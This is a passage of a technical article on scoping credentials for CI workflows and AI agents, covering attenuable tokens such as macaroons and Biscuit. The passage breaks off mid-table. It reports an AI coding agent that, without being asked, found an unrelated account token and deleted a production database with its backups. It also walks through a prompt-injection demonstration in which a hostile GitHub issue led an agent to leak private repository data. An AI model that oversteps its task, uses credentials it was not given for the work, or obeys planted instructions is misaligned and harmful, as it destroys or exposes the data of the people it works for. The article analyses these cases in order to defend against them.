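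A long-lived credential made the attack possible. It was a personal access token with permission to change the tags of tj-actions/changed-files. That repository used another action, which in turn used reviewdog/action-setup. The attacker compromised reviewdog/action-setup first and stole the token through it. Unit 42 later traced the attack back to November 2024.

### Keeping other code away from the token

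The company can split its workflow into two jobs on separate runners. The first job builds and tests the site using any actions the developers choose, but has no `id-token` permission. The second has the permission, but only downloads the finished files and uploads them to AWS. This prevents a hostile action in the first job from assuming the AWS role. The action could still alter the files, and the second job would upload them, acting as a confused deputy. A coding agent driven by a language model also belongs in the first job, since text planted in a pull request might otherwise lead it to use the role.

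Workflows can also refer to an action by the hash of an exact version, which nobody can point at different code. Only 30% of the workflow file changes that GitGuardian examined referred to tj-actions this way. GitHub's sample workflow for AWS uses a hash for the action that assumes the AWS role, but a movable tag for GitHub's own action that downloads the code. A hash doesn't fix the versions of other actions that the action uses, and tj-actions was compromised through an action two steps away.

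Attackers have kept using this route. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Workflows Attack Affects Hundreds of Repos, Thousands of Secrets* covers the GhostAction campaign of September 2025, in which intruders added malicious workflows to repositories to steal the secrets stored there. In May 2026, the Megalodon attack affected more than 5,500 repositories, according to ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories*. Also in 2026, attackers compromised the build system of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The intrusion began with a workflow that ran with the repository's own privileges when a stranger opened a pull request. Endor Labs reports that more than 10,000 workflows ran the malicious code, and that investigators linked the theft of credentials there to a later attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models.

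If the company had replaced its stored keys with the exchange, there would be no AWS key for an attack like GhostAction to steal. But an intruder who can add a workflow to `main` can still have it request a token whose subject matches the exact condition. GitHub lets an administrator use the subject to also require that the job come from a particular shared workflow. If few people can change the repository containing that workflow, write access to `web` is no longer enough to run arbitrary steps under the role.

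## The Railway token an AI coding agent used to delete a production database

A build job that exchanges an identity token has no long-lived key for anyone to find, but many hosting services still issue tokens that customers store in files. In April 2026, an AI coding agent found one of these tokens on a developer's machine and used it to delete a company's live database.

The deleted database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS kept it on Railway, a hosting platform. The two main accounts of the deletion come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and from Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

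### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had it running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of lasting storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
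3. It searched for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform. The request contained the token, the volume's identifier and the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`.
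5. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production (live) database. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

Crane says it took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted about it the next day, writing that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and referring to 23 April as the day before the incident. Leib (2026) implies in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that it happened on the Saturday, apparently confusing the date of the deletion with that of the post.

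Reports also differ on whether PocketOS got its data back. When Crane wrote the post, the company was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, still lists "significant data loss". But Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also says the recovery appears complete. The lasting harm was therefore the outage and a weekend of emergency work.

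Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the recovery took 30 minutes from when the company connected with Crane. That figure excludes the time Crane had already waited. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

### Three scopes for one token

The token's purpose, its owner's beliefs about it and its actual permissions were all different:

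| Action | Part of the token's purpose | Crane thought the token allowed it | Railway's API accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a custom domain | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete a staging volume | no | not stated | yes |
| Delete a production volume | no | no | yes |
| Change a project in another of the account's workspaces | no | not stated | yes |

Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete production volumes, and that Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning of this.

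Crane also claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource, but this is only partly right. Railway's *Public API* page describes three types of token. An account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging, within one project. None can be limited to particular operations. The agent found an account token, the broadest type.

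Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. It is doubtful that the right scope existed for managing domains. A company's custom domains normally point to its production environment, so PocketOS would have needed a project token for production. The documentation describes no way to let such a token change domains without also letting it delete volumes. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects, but probably not away from this database.

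### Why the written rules didn't limit the request

Cursor gives its agent standing instructions, and PocketOS had added safety rules. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The rule's literal wording didn't cover a request to a hosting service.

A better rule might have made the deletion less likely, but Railway would still have accepted the same requests. The model read the instructions on Crane's side. Railway's API received only the request and the token, and it treated them as it would have treated a request from a build job. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production systems. Such a check runs outside the model and can refuse a command, but only if it detects the danger from the command's text. Crane cites the advertising but doesn't establish whether the guardrails ever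 examined this request.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules. Crane called this a confession, and many news reports quoted it. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an earlier action whether or not it matches what led to that action, so the reply is not evidence of the agent's reasons. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating such details skeptically. Even the motive in the second step above, fixing the mismatch, is uncertain if Crane learned of it from the agent. The request is much better established, because Railway confirms it.

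### Six measures that might have helped

| Measure | Would it have stopped the call? | Would it have made the deletion reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to domains | yes | not needed |
| Token limited to staging | yes | not needed |
| Short-lived token | only if it had expired | no |
| Confirmation by a person | only if the person refused | no |
| Delayed deletion | no | yes, until the delay ended |
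| Backups under a different credential | no | yes, up to the last backup |

With a token limited to domains, the agent could still have removed PocketOS's domains and taken its service offline, but Crane could have added them back.

Railway already offered tokens limited to staging, and one would have suited the agent's task. PocketOS would still have needed a second token to manage production domains. A narrow token limits an agent only if the agent can't reach a broader credential, such as an account token in a file it can open.

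If Crane had created a short-lived token for an earlier change to the domains, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. While valid, it would have been just as dangerous, since the agent needed only seconds. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that never have to be saved in a file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and connecting this way doesn't remove old tokens from the machine, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

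Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, the first example in the post, would not meet this requirement, because an agent that can supply a volume's identifier can also supply its name. A text message to Crane's phone would have been much harder for the agent to get past, and Crane would most likely have refused the deletion, provided the message made clear that the volume held the production database. Requiring this kind of confirmation would also block legitimate unattended jobs that delete volumes, such as those that clear away test environments at night, so it might make sense to require it only in production.

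Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, keeps data for a while after the service accepts a request to delete it. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already had a 48-hour delay when the agent made its API call. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the same delay in the API would have left enough time to restore the data. It would not have prevented an outage. Railway's support bot explains in the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* that a soft-deleted volume is effectively frozen, so programs can't use it normally until someone restores it.

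The delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a rarely used database on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday, before anyone was back at work. Railway does email a restoration link when a deletion enters the queue, according to a reply to meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. And the delay covers only volume deletions. The same API can reset database passwords, so someone who stole an account token might be able to log in to the database and empty or copy its tables without deleting the volume.

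Separate backups would have protected against more of these possibilities. PocketOS could have run something like the nightly job, with a separate key and the copies stored elsewhere. The Railway token wouldn't have given the agent access to those copies, and PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of having to fall back on three-month-old data. Railway's own volume backups didn't appear to be separate, since Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the call only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS got its data back because these copies existed, but it hadn't known it could rely on them.

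### Who was at fault

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were part of the platform's design and affected every customer. Crane put off the question of the model's own responsibility. After the recovery, Crane told ABC, "I thought we were protected," and praised Cooper for acting quickly.

Cooper told ABC the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which it used to call a legacy endpoint (an older entry point to the API) that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab also wrote that the API had carried out a properly authenticated request, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required.

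The behaviour was less obscure than the word "legacy" suggests. Another customer's volume was deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the API documentation to that effect.

ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware later reported seeing no statement from either. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the incident an access control failure, and Aaron Rose of Check Point argues that every agent needs its own account with the least privilege possible. Both companies sell security products. Some Railway customers blamed Crane. One reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a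 random file should be fine.

PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere. But only Railway could have made its API refuse the call, and it didn't offer a token limited to the one job Crane had in mind. Railway is therefore mainly responsible for the token being able to do more than he intended.

### What Railway has changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API and began delaying backup deletions too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says that one request shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. Customers can't shorten the delay, according to the support bot's reply to a customer trying to delete a volume (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). This is inconvenient for people who want their data gone, but it also means that an agent can't complete a deletion early by repeating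 the request.

Railway has not introduced tokens limited to particular operations, and its documentation in early December 2026 still lists the same three types. It also supports OAuth, with permissions that the user approves, but intends this for outside applications. In August, a customer asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (dimau). The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

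Railway's *Changelog #0315* (November 2026) announces that workspace administrators can now list all of their workspace's tokens and revoke any of them. Previously, only a token's creator could see or revoke it. The change helps administrators find forgotten tokens, but each token still grants the same access. Railway's *Access groups* page advises treating a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

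Other companies have gone further in limiting tokens. Supabase, which hosts databases, made narrower tokens generally available on 6 October, according to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026). A customer can limit a token to chosen projects, make each capability read-only or read-write, and set an expiry date up to a year away. Supabase's MCP server checks these limits whenever an agent calls a tool. Buildkite, which runs build jobs, now lets customers choose permissions for the tokens its build machines use. New tokens still have full permissions by default, according to Buildkite's *Give agents only the access they need*, so a hurried developer could make Crane's mistake there too.

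Railway's own systems had a similar gap. On 20 October 2026, an attacker stole a credential that Railway's build servers used. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Railway had meant it only for completing builds, but an internal system for scheduling tasks also accepted it. The attacker used it to read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. Over the whole attack, which also involved other weaknesses, the attacker obtained variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 workspaces. In response, Railway invalidated every user session and token.

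For now, a customer who wants to keep an agent away from production can give it a project token for staging and remove broader tokens from its machine. Another option comes from a reply in *API Token Read Only Access* (mariocodesforfun), an earlier request for read-only access. According to the reply, tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them, so the customer can invite a separate user with a limited role, such as "deployer", and create the agent's token from that account. The agent can then do only what that role allows, but the customer has to choose from Railway's roles and can't limit one to managing domains.

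## Tokens whose holder can narrow them: macaroons and Biscuit

Crane had to choose from the kinds of token Railway offered, and none covered only domains. Some token designs let the holder derive a weaker token without contacting the service that issued the original. This is usually called attenuation.

Attenuation suits AI agents because they often start helpers. Suppose the company runs its applications on a hosting service, and a coding agent has a token that lets it read, change and restart all of them. To investigate errors that customers reported on the website, the agent starts a helper to search the logs of the application `web`. The logs contain text from strangers, so the helper should have as little access as possible. If the agent's token were a JSON Web Token, the agent could only pass on the whole token or ask the issuer for another, because any edit would invalidate the signature.

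### Three caveats for a helper

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that solves this problem. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a short code called a tag.

The tags come from HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message. Anyone with the key can compute the tag for any message. It is infeasible to compute a tag without the key or to recover the key from a tag.

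The hosting service has a secret root key for the company, K. It makes the agent's macaroon by choosing an identifier and computing the first tag, T0. The agent then adds three caveats for the helper:

```
T0 = HMAC(K,  "token-4812")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "app = web")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "operation = read")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "time < 2026-12-01 14:00")
```

Each tag is the key for the next. The agent gives the helper the identifier, the text of the caveats, and T3, but keeps T0 for itself.

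When the helper asks for a log at 13:40, the service makes these checks:

1. It uses the identifier to find K.
2. It recomputes all four tags from K and the text in the token, and compares the last one with T3. If they match, nobody has altered the text.
3. It tests each caveat against the request. The request has to be for `web`, has to be a read, and has to arrive before 14:00.

The service doesn't need a record of the helper's token, and may never have received one with these caveats before.

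The helper can narrow the token further, for a helper of its own, because the key for the next tag is T3. It can't widen the token:

| What the helper tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the caveat `lines <= 100` | Works, if the service supports that caveat |
| Delete the time limit | Fails, because the shorter token needs the tag T2 |
| Change `read` to `write` | Fails, because computing the new tags requires T1 |
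| Add `operation = write` | The tag is valid, but no request is both a read and a write |
| Use the token at 14:05 | The tag is valid, but the service refuses the request |

The agent's original macaroon is as powerful as before, so the agent has to keep it where the helper can't read it.

López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) studies the macaroon design formally, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete security proofs for three versions of it. In their Python prototype, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon about 96, fast enough that a program could make a new token for every request.

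### Caveats the service has to understand

HMAC protects the text of a caveat, but the service has to interpret it. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, the service accepts a request only if it can establish that every caveat is true. It therefore refuses a token with a caveat it doesn't recognize, as sshd refuses a certificate with an unknown critical option. This is safe, but holders can use only the kinds of restriction that the service's developers have written code to check.

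Macaroons would have helped Crane only if Railway's API could check a caveat limiting which operations a token allows. But a single check on the operation's name would have let every customer choose their own combination of operations, so Railway wouldn't have had to predict that someone would want a token for domains.

A missing caveat is more dangerous than one the service doesn't recognize. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that offers only reading and later adds deletion. Older macaroons may have no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one, and would then let their holders delete files. The service can prevent this by refusing deletion to all macaroons issued before the change, or by including in each macaroon the version of the service it was meant for.

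A macaroon with no caveats, like the agent's, permits everything. The hosting company Fly.io advises services never to accept such a macaroon, so a real service would add at least one caveat before giving the agent its token.

### Approval from another service

A third-party caveat requires proof from some other service. Suppose an administrator wants the coding agent to deploy new versions of `web` only with a person's approval, and the company has an approval service that can send messages to people's phones. The administrator adds a third-party caveat before giving the agent its token:

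1. The administrator's software picks a random key, R. It encrypts R and the condition "a person approves the deployment of web" so that only the approval service can read them. It also encrypts R under the token's current tag. It puts both encrypted texts in the caveat and computes the next tag.
2. When the agent wants to deploy, it sends the first encrypted text to the approval service.
3. The approval service decrypts the text and asks a person. If the person agrees, the service uses R as the root key for a small macaroon, called a discharge. It can add caveats to the discharge, such as an expiry in five minutes.
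4. The agent binds the discharge to its own token, which prevents any other service that receives the discharge from reusing it. It then sends both to the hosting service.
5. The hosting service recomputes the tags of the agent's token. One of them is the tag that encrypts R, so the service can recover R and verify the discharge.

The agent can't forge an approval, because it never had the tag that encrypts R. The hosting service doesn't contact the approval service and needn't know that it exists. Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io demonstrates this in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024) with a Slack bot that authorizes requests to Fly.io, even though the platform has no code for dealing with Slack. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself. Customers of a service that used macaroons could add one without waiting for the company to build it.

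A third-party caveat applies to every request made with the token, so this agent would need approval even to read a log. The administrator could instead give it two tokens, one that only reads and one that can deploy with approval. The administrator also wrote the condition before anyone knew which version the agent would deploy, so the approval isn't limited to a particular version. The approval service could limit it by showing the person a version number and adding a caveat for that version to the discharge, provided that the hosting service can check the caveat.

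### Biscuit's signatures and rules

Verifying a macaroon requires the root key, which also lets its holder create macaroons with any permissions. If ten of a company's services had to verify the same macaroons, the company could give each of them the key, but an intruder in any one service could then create tokens for all ten. Alternatively, only one service could hold the key, and the other nine would have to send it every token for verification.

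Biscuit is a newer token that avoids this by using public-key signatures. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives a second reason for developing it: macaroon caveats are just strings of bytes, so every service has to invent its own way to write and test them. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organization, now hosts the project.

A Biscuit token is a chain of blocks. The issuer writes the permissions in the first block and generates a new key pair. It signs the block and the new public key with its root private key, and puts the new private key in the token. To narrow the token, a holder writes another block, generates another key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the private key from the token. The holder then replaces that private key with the new one. Whoever receives the narrowed token can't remove the added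 block, because that would require the private key the holder took out.

A holder can also seal the token by replacing the private key with a final signature. Nobody can then narrow it any further.

The blocks contain facts and rules in a version of Datalog, a logic language. The first block of the coding agent's token could state three permissions:

```
right("web", "read");
right("web", "restart");
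right("checkout", "read");
```

For the helper, the agent would add a block with two checks:

```
check if resource("web"), operation("read");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-01T14:00:00Z;
```

At each request, the service supplies the resource, the operation and the current time as facts. It also has a rule of its own:

```
allow if resource($r), operation($o), right($r, $o);
```

A request succeeds if every check passes and the service's rule finds a matching permission. A dishonest helper could add a validly signed block containing the fact `right("payroll", "read")`, but it would not gain access, because the service's rules normally use only facts from the first block and from the service itself, according to Biscuit's specification. A rule can also use facts from a block signed by an outside party whose public key it explicitly trusts. Such a block can serve the same purpose as a discharge,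 for example by recording a person's approval.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a new token | Anyone with the root key | Anyone with the root private key |
| Who can verify a token | Anyone with the root key | Anyone with the root public key |
| Who can narrow a token | Any holder | Any holder, unless the token is sealed |

With Biscuit, the company can give the public key to all ten services, and an intruder in one of them can't create tokens. Each service still has to supply the right facts. Biscuit defines a shared language for writing checks, but the services must also use the same names. If one service calls the application `web` and another calls it `website`, the helper's token for `web` will fail at the second.

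Biscuit tokens are small enough for ordinary web requests. In an example from Biscuit's library documentation, a token with four permissions is 249 bytes and grows to 385 bytes after a holder adds one check.

### Macaroons in production at Fly.io

Fly.io runs customers' programs on virtual machines around the world. Its old tokens were too powerful, and it spent more than two years replacing them with macaroons. In *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), it calls itself the internet's largest user of them.

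The company has thousands of servers and didn't want a break-in on one of them to expose the root keys, so it keeps the keys in a separate verification service on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. The service is about 5,000 lines of code and stores one root key for each customer organization. Derived tokens need no records, so the database is only a few dozen megabytes.

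Other servers rely on this service to check whether a tag is valid, but a local cache handles more than 98% of verifications. Macaroons suit caching unusually well because once a server has confirmed that a macaroon is valid, it can use the tag to verify any narrower macaroon derived from it. The server still checks the caveats on every request.

Caching makes revocation harder, since a server might keep accepting a token from its cache after Fly.io has revoked it. Every Fly.io macaroon starts with a random value, and the verification service keeps a list of revoked values. Servers regularly fetch new entries from this list and delete the matching tokens from their caches. A server that loses contact with the service for too long discards its entire cache.

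A single entry in a revocation list revokes a macaroon and every token derived from it, because they all start with the same random value. This is convenient after a theft, but if only the helper's token leaked, this system would have to revoke the coding agent's token too. Biscuit gives every block its own revocation identifier, so a service could reject the helper's block and leave the agent's token working. The service would still have to keep a current list of revoked identifiers, although, as with SSH certificates, tokens that expire within minutes hardly need one.

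Macaroons and Biscuits are both bearer tokens, so if the helper's macaroon leaked at 13:45, a thief could read the logs of `web` for 15 minutes. A caveat can make a stolen token harder to use by naming a network address or requiring a signature from a particular private key, and Fly.io uses caveats in this way:

- A customer's main token carries a third-party caveat for the login service. The token lists permissions but doesn't work without a discharge that proves who is using it, so Fly.io considers it almost safe to email.
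- A running program can't log in as a person. For programs, the verification service issues a copy of the customer's token without the login caveat and usually without an expiry date. It can do this because it has the root key, and it requires a valid login discharge first. Fly.io's software can then add a caveat that locks the copy to one virtual machine.
- The program that starts customers' machines needs their passwords and keys. Its token can read an organization's secrets only with a discharge, which it gets by proving that it has a token with permissions for that organization.

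An intruder who takes over one of Fly.io's physical servers therefore gets only the tokens that customers' programs have used on that server.

Fly.io had hoped that customers would narrow their own tokens too, but reports that they mostly don't. It gives no figure and says only that its own software narrows tokens far more often. Some roles are also awkward to express because a caveat can only remove permissions. Fly.io is still happy with the result. When it published the 2025 post, nobody had needed to intervene in an incident with the token system for more than a year.

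Few other companies have adopted macaroons. In a talk, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. Fly.io wrote its own implementation partly because the existing ones treated caveats as untyped data, which it considered too ambiguous.

### Passing narrower tokens between AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would use these tokens for groups of AI agents. One of them, *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), builds on Biscuit. In one example, a person's system gives a coordinating agent permission to search and to send email for 30 minutes, with a budget of 5 dollars. The coordinator gives a research agent run by another organization only the permission to search, with a budget of 1 dollar. Each block names the agent that wrote it and the agent that receives the token, and gives a reason. A search tool can verify the whole chain itself and log who delegated what to whom.

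The protocol's overhead was negligible. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and in a test with two language model calls, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of a total of about 2.75 seconds.

Prakash also reports that the system rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. These were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and ordinary JSON Web Tokens also stopped four of the six. The other two, delegating more times than the token allowed and leaving out the reason, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The test therefore confirms only that the software enforces its own rules. It doesn't test what a misled agent could do with the permissions it has, which Prakash leaves out of scope.

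Such a chain can't enforce the budgets, for example, because a service that receives a token with a 50-cent limit doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. The agent could spend 50 cents several times, or give ten helpers valid tokens for 50 cents each. Enforcing a total requires a shared record of spending, which Prakash leaves to the software that runs the agents.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons. Each agent adds its name to the token, along with a caveat listing the permissions that the next agent may use. Before a service acts on a request, it sends the token to the central issuer. The issuer allows the action only if every caveat lists it and the user and every agent named in the token have that permission themselves. This prevents one kind of confused deputy, because an agent that isn't allowed to read salaries can't get them by asking one that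 is.

That protection depends on the names being true. HMAC shows that nobody changed a name after an agent wrote it, but a malicious agent could write the name of an agent with more permissions instead of its own. Veski and colleagues assume the agents' software is honest, though the models may make mistakes or follow planted instructions. For less trusted agents, they suggest having the network software add the names, or having each agent sign its own entry.

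Veski and colleagues compare their system with OAuth token exchange, in which an agent asks the issuer for a narrower token at every delegation. Narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than exchanging a token. But a full request in their prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, and calls to the language model took about 10 of those, so saving a fraction of a millisecond hardly matters yet. Their services also still contact the issuer before every action. A company whose agents all use one issuer may be better off with token exchange, since the issuer can then keep a record of every token. Narrowing tokens offline has a clearer advantage when agents belong to organizations with no issuer in common. Biscuit suits that case better, because a macaroon's root key can't safely leave the organization that issued the macaroon.

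*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tying each token to an agent's private key, which would make a stolen token less useful. The key stays in a wallet, a separate program where the language model can't read it. In the paper's example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to plan a trip, and the coordinator lets a flight agent hold seats for up to $1,500. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes that permission and issues one for buying the tickets. Services check online whether a token has been revoked, which adds a delay that Subramanian and Sengupta consider acceptable in most cases.

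Each agent in this design writes a new token with its own statement of permissions, so a service has to compare that statement with the one before it. Comparing two budgets is simple arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether permission to book a trip includes permission to hold a seat, and Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the answer depends on the subject. A macaroon doesn't require this comparison because every earlier caveat still applies.

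None of these designs protects an agent from what its helpers report. If someone plants instructions in the logs of `web`, the helper can't restart or change anything with its narrow token, but it may repeat the instructions in its report. The coding agent that reads the report still has a token for every application. It would be safer if it also worked with a narrowed token and left the original with a program that doesn't read the logs.

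Someone also has to decide which permissions to remove. Fly.io's customers rarely removed any, and a language model might omit a restriction by mistake or because of instructions planted in text it reads. Ordinary code can more reliably add the caveats whenever an agent starts a helper, for instance by making every log search read-only with a limit of 30 minutes. Fixed rules work for tasks that developers can predict. For other tasks, Veski and colleagues use a model to choose the first token's permissions based on the user's request. As Zhou and Zhang point out, attenuation then stops later agents from expanding those permissions, but the original choice may still depend on a model.

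## Permissions cut to each task for language-model agents

The holder of a macaroon or a Biscuit can narrow it, but someone still has to decide which permissions a task needs. Companies rarely make that decision for every task their staff do. They give each employee the permissions of a role, because changing a person's access several times a day would take too much work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents don't need this compromise, since their tasks arrive as text that a program can read at once. Under this and similar proposals, an agent gets its permissions one task at a time:

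1. A person or a program assigns the task in writing.
2. A program outside the agent works out which permissions the task needs.
3. An issuer creates a credential with those permissions and a short lifetime.
4. The services that the agent uses check each request against the credential.
5. When the task ends, the issuer revokes the credential or lets it expire.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. A demonstration from 2025 illustrates why people consider it worth the trouble.

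### A stranger's instructions and a valid token

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack that two of the company's researchers carried out on a test account in May 2025. They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the account through GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets a language model use GitHub's functions as tools. The account had a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories.

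Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers opened one that contained instructions for an agent, then asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. The agent's requests fell into three groups:

| Request | Why GitHub allowed it | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | The user may read them | The user |
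| Read files in the private repositories | The user may read them | The hostile issue |
| Open a pull request in the public repository, with private details in it | The user may do so | The hostile issue |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the account holder's plan to move to South America, and a salary. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose to always allow such calls.

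The attack didn't need a bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the server acts through the user's account. GitHub received a genuine token and requests that the token's owner was entitled to make. A request doesn't show whose idea it was, so the agent became a confused deputy. GitHub also checked each request separately, although the harm came from the combination. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls that combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Surapani and colleagues propose that the enforcement point consider where the text that prompted an action came from, as well as what the credential allows.

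*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a user who logs in with an older type of GitHub token that covers all their repositories. With the server's August 2026 release, the agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing one repository's issues takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have stopped the attack at the second row of the table, though the hostile issue could still have made the summary misleading.

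But if the user's next task is to fix a failing build, the agent needs to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this reason. It recommends a rule, enforced by software it sells, that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would also have blocked the second group of requests, but it would hinder any task that involves two repositories.

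### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

MCP sets rules for how an agent's software gets a token. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version of MCP, which tightens these rules, and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Its rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs locally on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, so the standard still allows a broad personal token stored on a laptop.

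The rules build on OAuth and involve the MCP server, an authorization server that issues tokens, and the client, which is the software that runs the agent. In outline:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server answers with status 401, says where to find its authorization server, and should list the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser and asks for those scopes. It has to name the MCP server for which it wants the token.
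3. If the user agrees, the authorization server issues an access token, and the client attaches it to every request.
4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it is the token's intended audience. It must not accept tokens meant for other services, or pass them on.
5. If a later request needs more, the server should answer with status 403 and the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a new token, in what the specification calls step-up authorization.

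The audience check would not have stopped the attack on the GitHub account, because a token issued for GitHub's MCP server would have had the right audience throughout.

Step-up authorization suits agents because they can start with few permissions and request more as needed. But the specification tells clients to include their existing scopes in each new request, so that they don't lose permissions needed for other work. The token therefore tends to accumulate scopes over a long session. An agent that gained write access to fix a build could still have that access when it later reads hostile issues, a task that doesn't require it. Each server's developers also choose its scopes, and `files:read` might cover every file the user has. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in such standards as coarse.

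### Choosing permissions from the task's text

Noyan's design assigns permissions before the agent starts, and it grants a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is a fixed limit on the permissions available to the user's department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The third is a list of combinations that company policy forbids, such as reading a database and sending web requests to outside addresses. If a task would get both, the system removes the permission to send web requests.

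The classifier gives each of 15 permissions a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task requires it. In the recommended configuration, it grants a high-risk permission only above 0.8, a medium-risk one above 0.6 and a low-risk one above 0.4. Reading a database is a high-risk permission, so the agent would not get access if the classifier's confidence were 0.75.

Noyan tested the design on 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. A language model had generated them and labelled each with the fewest permissions it required, and an expert who labelled tasks independently agreed almost completely. The main classifier, RoBERTa-large, learned from 500 of the tasks, and the other 100 served as the test. Noyan compared it with a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which got instructions and six examples. With slightly looser thresholds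 than the recommended ones for RoBERTa-large, the results were:

| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
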